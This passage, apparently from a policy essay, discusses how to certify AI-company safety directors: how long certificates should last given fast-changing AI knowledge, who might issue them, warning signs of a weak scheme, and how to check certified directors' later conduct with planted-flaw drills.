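The certifying body may also want to use AI, for example to mark written answers. ISO/IEC require it to have experts check the results, keep people in charge, show that the marking is fair, and tell candidates when they are dealing with an AI system. It should also avoid using one company's model to mark that company's directors, because those who failed would be unlikely to trust the marks, even if they were fair.

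### How long the certificate should last

Some knowledge about AI goes out of date within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63% on 3 September. The ARC Prize Foundation reports these scores in *ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (all 2026). Astra scored almost 100% with software features that OpenAI had designed, so 63% is the fairer comparison. If a director learned in the spring that models can't solve these puzzles, that knowledge was out of date by the summer.

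Company rules change too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is its framework for severe risks. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped a promise to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A director who passed an exam on the old policy in January would have had outdated knowledge of its most important promise a month later.

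A certifying body can work out a renewal period by giving each kind of content a half-life, the time in which half of it goes out of date. The share still correct after *t* years is 0.5^(*t*/*h*), where *h* is the half-life. The half-lives here are guesses.

| What the questions test | Questions | Half-life | Out of date after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting skills, such as asking for the range behind a number | 30 | 10 years | 2.0 |
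| Laws and company frameworks | 20 | 2 years | 5.9 |
| What current models can do | 10 | 6 months | 7.5 |
| **Total** | **60** | | **15.4** |

About a quarter of the exam is out of date after a year. A director who scored 48, learned nothing new and gave the same answers a year later would score about 36. The pass mark is 41, and this director would fall below it after about six months.

Testing everybody twice a year would be expensive, and most of the drop in scores comes from the ten questions on current models. If the examiners replaced those with questions on lasting skills, the same director would still score about 41 after 12 months. A one-year certificate would then be reasonable, with a short update every six months on what models can now do. After an event like the Hugging Face breach, directors should get the update within weeks.

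The certifying body can replace the guessed half-lives with measured ones by having experts answer last year's paper again and counting the answers that have changed. ISO/IEC's grounds for choosing a renewal interval include the pace of technological change, the maturity of the field and the harm an incompetent person could do. All three favour a short interval for safety directors. For comparison, the CISSP certification lasts three years, and nearly half of the 60-question exam above would be out of date by then.

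Renewal also has to include some testing, since attendance credits don't show what a director learned. But if each yearly renewal wrongly fails 5% of competent directors, 23% of them will fail at least once in five years. A director who fails should get one more attempt, with new questions, before losing the right to vote.

### Who could issue it

The most likely new issuer is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the three companies' work on a standards body on 15 September 2026. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

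Under the plan Stan described on 28 September, the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody had yet set out what it could do to a company that ignored the standards. The plan didn't include certifying directors, though a body that certifies auditors would already have much of what it needs to certify the directors who read the audits.

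FINRA, the stockbrokers' body that the companies took as their model, can expel member firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, supervises it and reviews its rules, according to the Cato Institute (2026). Writing in Lawfare in April, Thomas (2026) had proposed a federally supervised version for AI, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for one in July. Stan reports that the three companies also wanted federal oversight, but that a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

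FINRA is a much weaker model without the supervisor, because the companies could then set the standard at whatever their present directors can already meet.

California enacted a law on 9 September 2026 that will create a public register, but for auditors rather than directors (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that AI companies need to comply with state law. An earlier version of the bill would have started the register two years sooner.

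Auditors must list any certifications they hold, but the law doesn't require them to have one or pass an exam. The audit firm must make sure that the people on each audit together have the necessary knowledge and skill. The register has to state that California doesn't endorse anyone on it. Auditors need registration to work, as with a licence, but it shows less about their skill than many certificates do.

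Several of the law's other rules would suit a directors' scheme. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the register's website, and the state keeps the reports for ten years after the auditor leaves. Auditors aren't allowed to check their own work, and must write down what they were unable to examine. An earlier version of the law barred them from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it, but the final version only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit. A certifying body should adopt the longer ban for its examiners, since a well-paid job at a developer is a more realistic temptation than a bribe.

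Existing professional bodies are another possibility. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the White House Accord for not defining who is qualified to carry out its independent assessments, and calls for minimum qualifications for assessors. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from the rule, but the Accord does lack this definition. The article also describes a scheme from an accountants' association and a partner that certifies AI agents and retests them every quarter. The scheme certifies products, not directors, but it shows that an established body can commit to retesting more than once a year.

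The best available choice is probably an independent certifier that already meets ISO/IEC 17024 and has no developer among its owners. The planned authority could then require its members to appoint certified directors, which would bring the certifier candidates, something the software engineering exam never had.

### Signs that a scheme is failing

A very high pass rate is the easiest warning to spot. An exam that classifies 80% of each group correctly should pass 80% of candidates if every one of them is competent, and fewer if some aren't. If 95% of a large group pass, the exam is easier than the certifying body claims. It can also estimate how many candidates are competent:

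share competent = (pass rate − share of unqualified people who pass) / (share of competent people who pass − share of unqualified people who pass)

With the 64 passes out of 200 above, the formula gives (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 20%, which matches the 40 competent people of the 200. To use the formula, the certifying body first has to try its exam on people whose competence it already knows.

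Other signs need no arithmetic:

- Every serving director passes, and outsiders with similar experience don't.
- People who took one particular course pass far more often than others with equally good records.
- The certifying body has never withdrawn a certificate or upheld an appeal.
- The same cases come back year after year.
- The pass mark falls shortly before a deadline for filling committee seats.
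- A company cites its directors' certificates as evidence that a model is safe.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. For instance, a good course should produce better candidates, and a new scheme may have had no reason to withdraw a certificate. The certifying body should have to publish the explanation with its pass rates every year.

### Checking certificates against later conduct

ISO/IEC calls monitoring certified people between tests "surveillance". Surveillance has to rely on things that directors do every few months, because accidents are too rare to be much use.

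The certifying body could run a drill with a company's permission. The company tells its directors that one of this year's board papers will contain a planted flaw. Before the meeting, each director sends the certifying body their written questions on every paper. The chair reveals the flaw before anyone votes, so that nobody makes a real decision on false information. A director who has been warned will read more carefully than usual, so the drill is better evidence of whether they can find a flaw than of whether they normally look for one.

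The sample might be just large enough. If certified directors found the flaw 80% of the time and others found it 40% of the time, a comparison would need about 23 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the others found it 60% of the time, the comparison would need about 80 people in each group, which is probably more than these committees have. Giving each director several drills with different flaws would help.

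The certifying body should also follow candidates who fail. Some will join boards at companies that don't require the certificate, and their conduct there is the only evidence of how many good directors the scheme turns away. A vote against the chief executive is the hardest conduct to check, because minutes often record only the board's decision. Companies could agree to record each director's vote and reasons when the board decides on a release, and to let the certifying body read these records in confidence after two years, when the commercial secrets in them will have lost most of their value.
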